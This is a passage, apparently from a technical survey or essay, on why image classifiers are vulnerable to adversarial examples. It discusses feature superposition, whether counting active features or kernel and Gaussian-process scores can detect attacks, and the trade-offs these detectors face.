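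Fragile cues also don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. Comparing the attacked network with a second one is more likely to expose an attack that exploits a blind spot than one that exploits a fragile cue, because fragile cues are a property of the data and the second network is likely to make the same mistake.

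### Interference between stored patterns

Recent papers investigate whether adversarial examples arise from how networks store information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that a layer represents many more patterns than it has units. Each pattern, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores thousands of patterns, their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Superposition works because few patterns occur in any one image, and the interference between them is usually small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the same trade-off between how many patterns a layer can store and how much they interfere.

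An attacker can make the interference large by activating many patterns slightly. Suppose that 100 patterns each overlap with the "fur" direction by 0.1, and that a fur signal below 0.3 has no effect on the network. Activating one of these patterns by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the fur signal, but activating all 100 by that amount adds 0.5, and the network responds as if the image contained fur. The perturbation looks like noise because the 100 patterns need not be related to fur or to each other. The attacker can repeat this at each layer.

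Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the inputs sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, which suggests that each affects the other. However, vulnerability dropped in one arrangement, where the directions for different patterns lie on the same line but point opposite ways, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

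The evidence from realistic networks is less direct because nobody can yet control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active patterns. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones, and they interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

They also counted the active patterns on 100,000 images per condition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 patterns, images altered by the fast gradient sign method 128, and images altered by projected gradient descent 351. The published standard errors imply standard deviations across images of about 21 for clean images and 36 for those altered by projected gradient descent. If the counts roughly follow bell curves, using them as a detection score would give an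 AUROC close to 1 against projected gradient descent, but only about 0.53 against the fast gradient sign method.

A kernel score might also detect an excess of active patterns, because the excess should move the features away from those of ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis did not test this, and their attacks were not designed to evade a detector. To evade one, an attacker could add a penalty for activating too many patterns. In Capelli and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer of a VGG16 did little better than chance against projected gradient descent, so the excess does not guarantee that a distance score will work.

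Superposition also limits any score computed from a single layer. Suppose that in two dimensions the direction for fur is (1, 0), and two unrelated patterns have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Activating each of the unrelated patterns by 0.625 gives (1, 0), the same vector as real fur, so any kernel on this layer gives both cases the same score. A kernel on an earlier layer might separate them if the patterns are still distinct there.

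The superposition account is compatible with the experiment on relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations combine patterns that are useful on ordinary images, so a new network can learn from them. If they are right that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, making a network robust requires giving up some of its capacity.

### Near the data, or easy to move

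All these explanations imply the same dilemma for a detector. A small perturbation keeps an image close to a familiar one, so a score that changes smoothly with the distance between inputs will hardly respond. A score built on features that react sharply to small changes can respond, but an attacker can use that sensitivity to control the score.

The concentric spheres illustrate the first difficulty. Under the r/l limit, an attack of size 0.18 can raise the posterior standard deviation by 0.5 only if the length scale is at most 0.36. But the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, or about 3.5 such length scales, and a typical pair is further apart. With 10,000 training points and a length scale of 0.36, almost every new point on the sphere would have a variance above 0.99, so the detector would flag ordinary inputs along with the attacks.

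In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) prove that a Gaussian process cannot have both a fixed security guarantee and useful generalisation. They define a secure classifier that gives an input the label of a training example only if the input lies within a fixed radius of it, and rejects everything else. The radius is small enough that no image inside it belongs to another class. A Gaussian process is equivalent to this classifier only if its kernel gives every pair of different training examples zero similarity. The kernel matrix is then the identity matrix, and every prediction copies a single training example. Once the process generalises by combining several examples, it also classifies inputs outside the safe radius, where the guarantee does not apply. The proof does not show that attacks will succeed there.

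Their experiments on eight two-class tasks show a similar trade-off. For each task, they trained two Gaussian processes, one with a short length scale and one with a long one, and attacked both with adversarial examples generated using other models. The short length scale did better against one-step attacks that changed every input value, while the long one did better against optimised attacks with small perturbations. Changing the length scale changed which attacks worked but did not remove the vulnerability.

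Grosse and colleagues also let the process reject inputs for which its output was 0, meaning that they were far from all the training data. Rejecting these inputs made no difference with a long length scale and usually helped with a short one. It had little effect on accuracy for ordinary data on most tasks, but on one set of Android malware it reduced accuracy at the short length scale from 94% to 54.4%, because the process rejected so many ordinary programs.

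Applying the kernel to the network's features avoids the problem with distances between inputs but introduces the second difficulty. In the earlier example of ten flexible residual blocks, a budget of 8/255 per colour value allows the features to move by over 1,000 units. A large move helps the detector only if it ends far from the training data, and the attacker has much influence over where it ends. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, while ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the attacker can choose the direction of the move as well as its length unless the features respond to only a few kinds of change.

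Tighter limits on the network reduce how much an attacker can change the features, but they also make the features less sensitive to real differences between images. A detector needs features that respond only to content, and Tramèr's theorem implies that building them is about as hard as building a robust classifier.

Adversarial training makes some progress in this direction. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations of Euclidean size up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgement of what the images showed, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect. For these networks, a change that moved the features to another class often changed what people saw.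 A comment on the essay objects that adversarial training may only treat the symptoms, because the developer must specify in advance which changes an attacker may make. Features that resist small Euclidean perturbations may still move sharply under other kinds of change.
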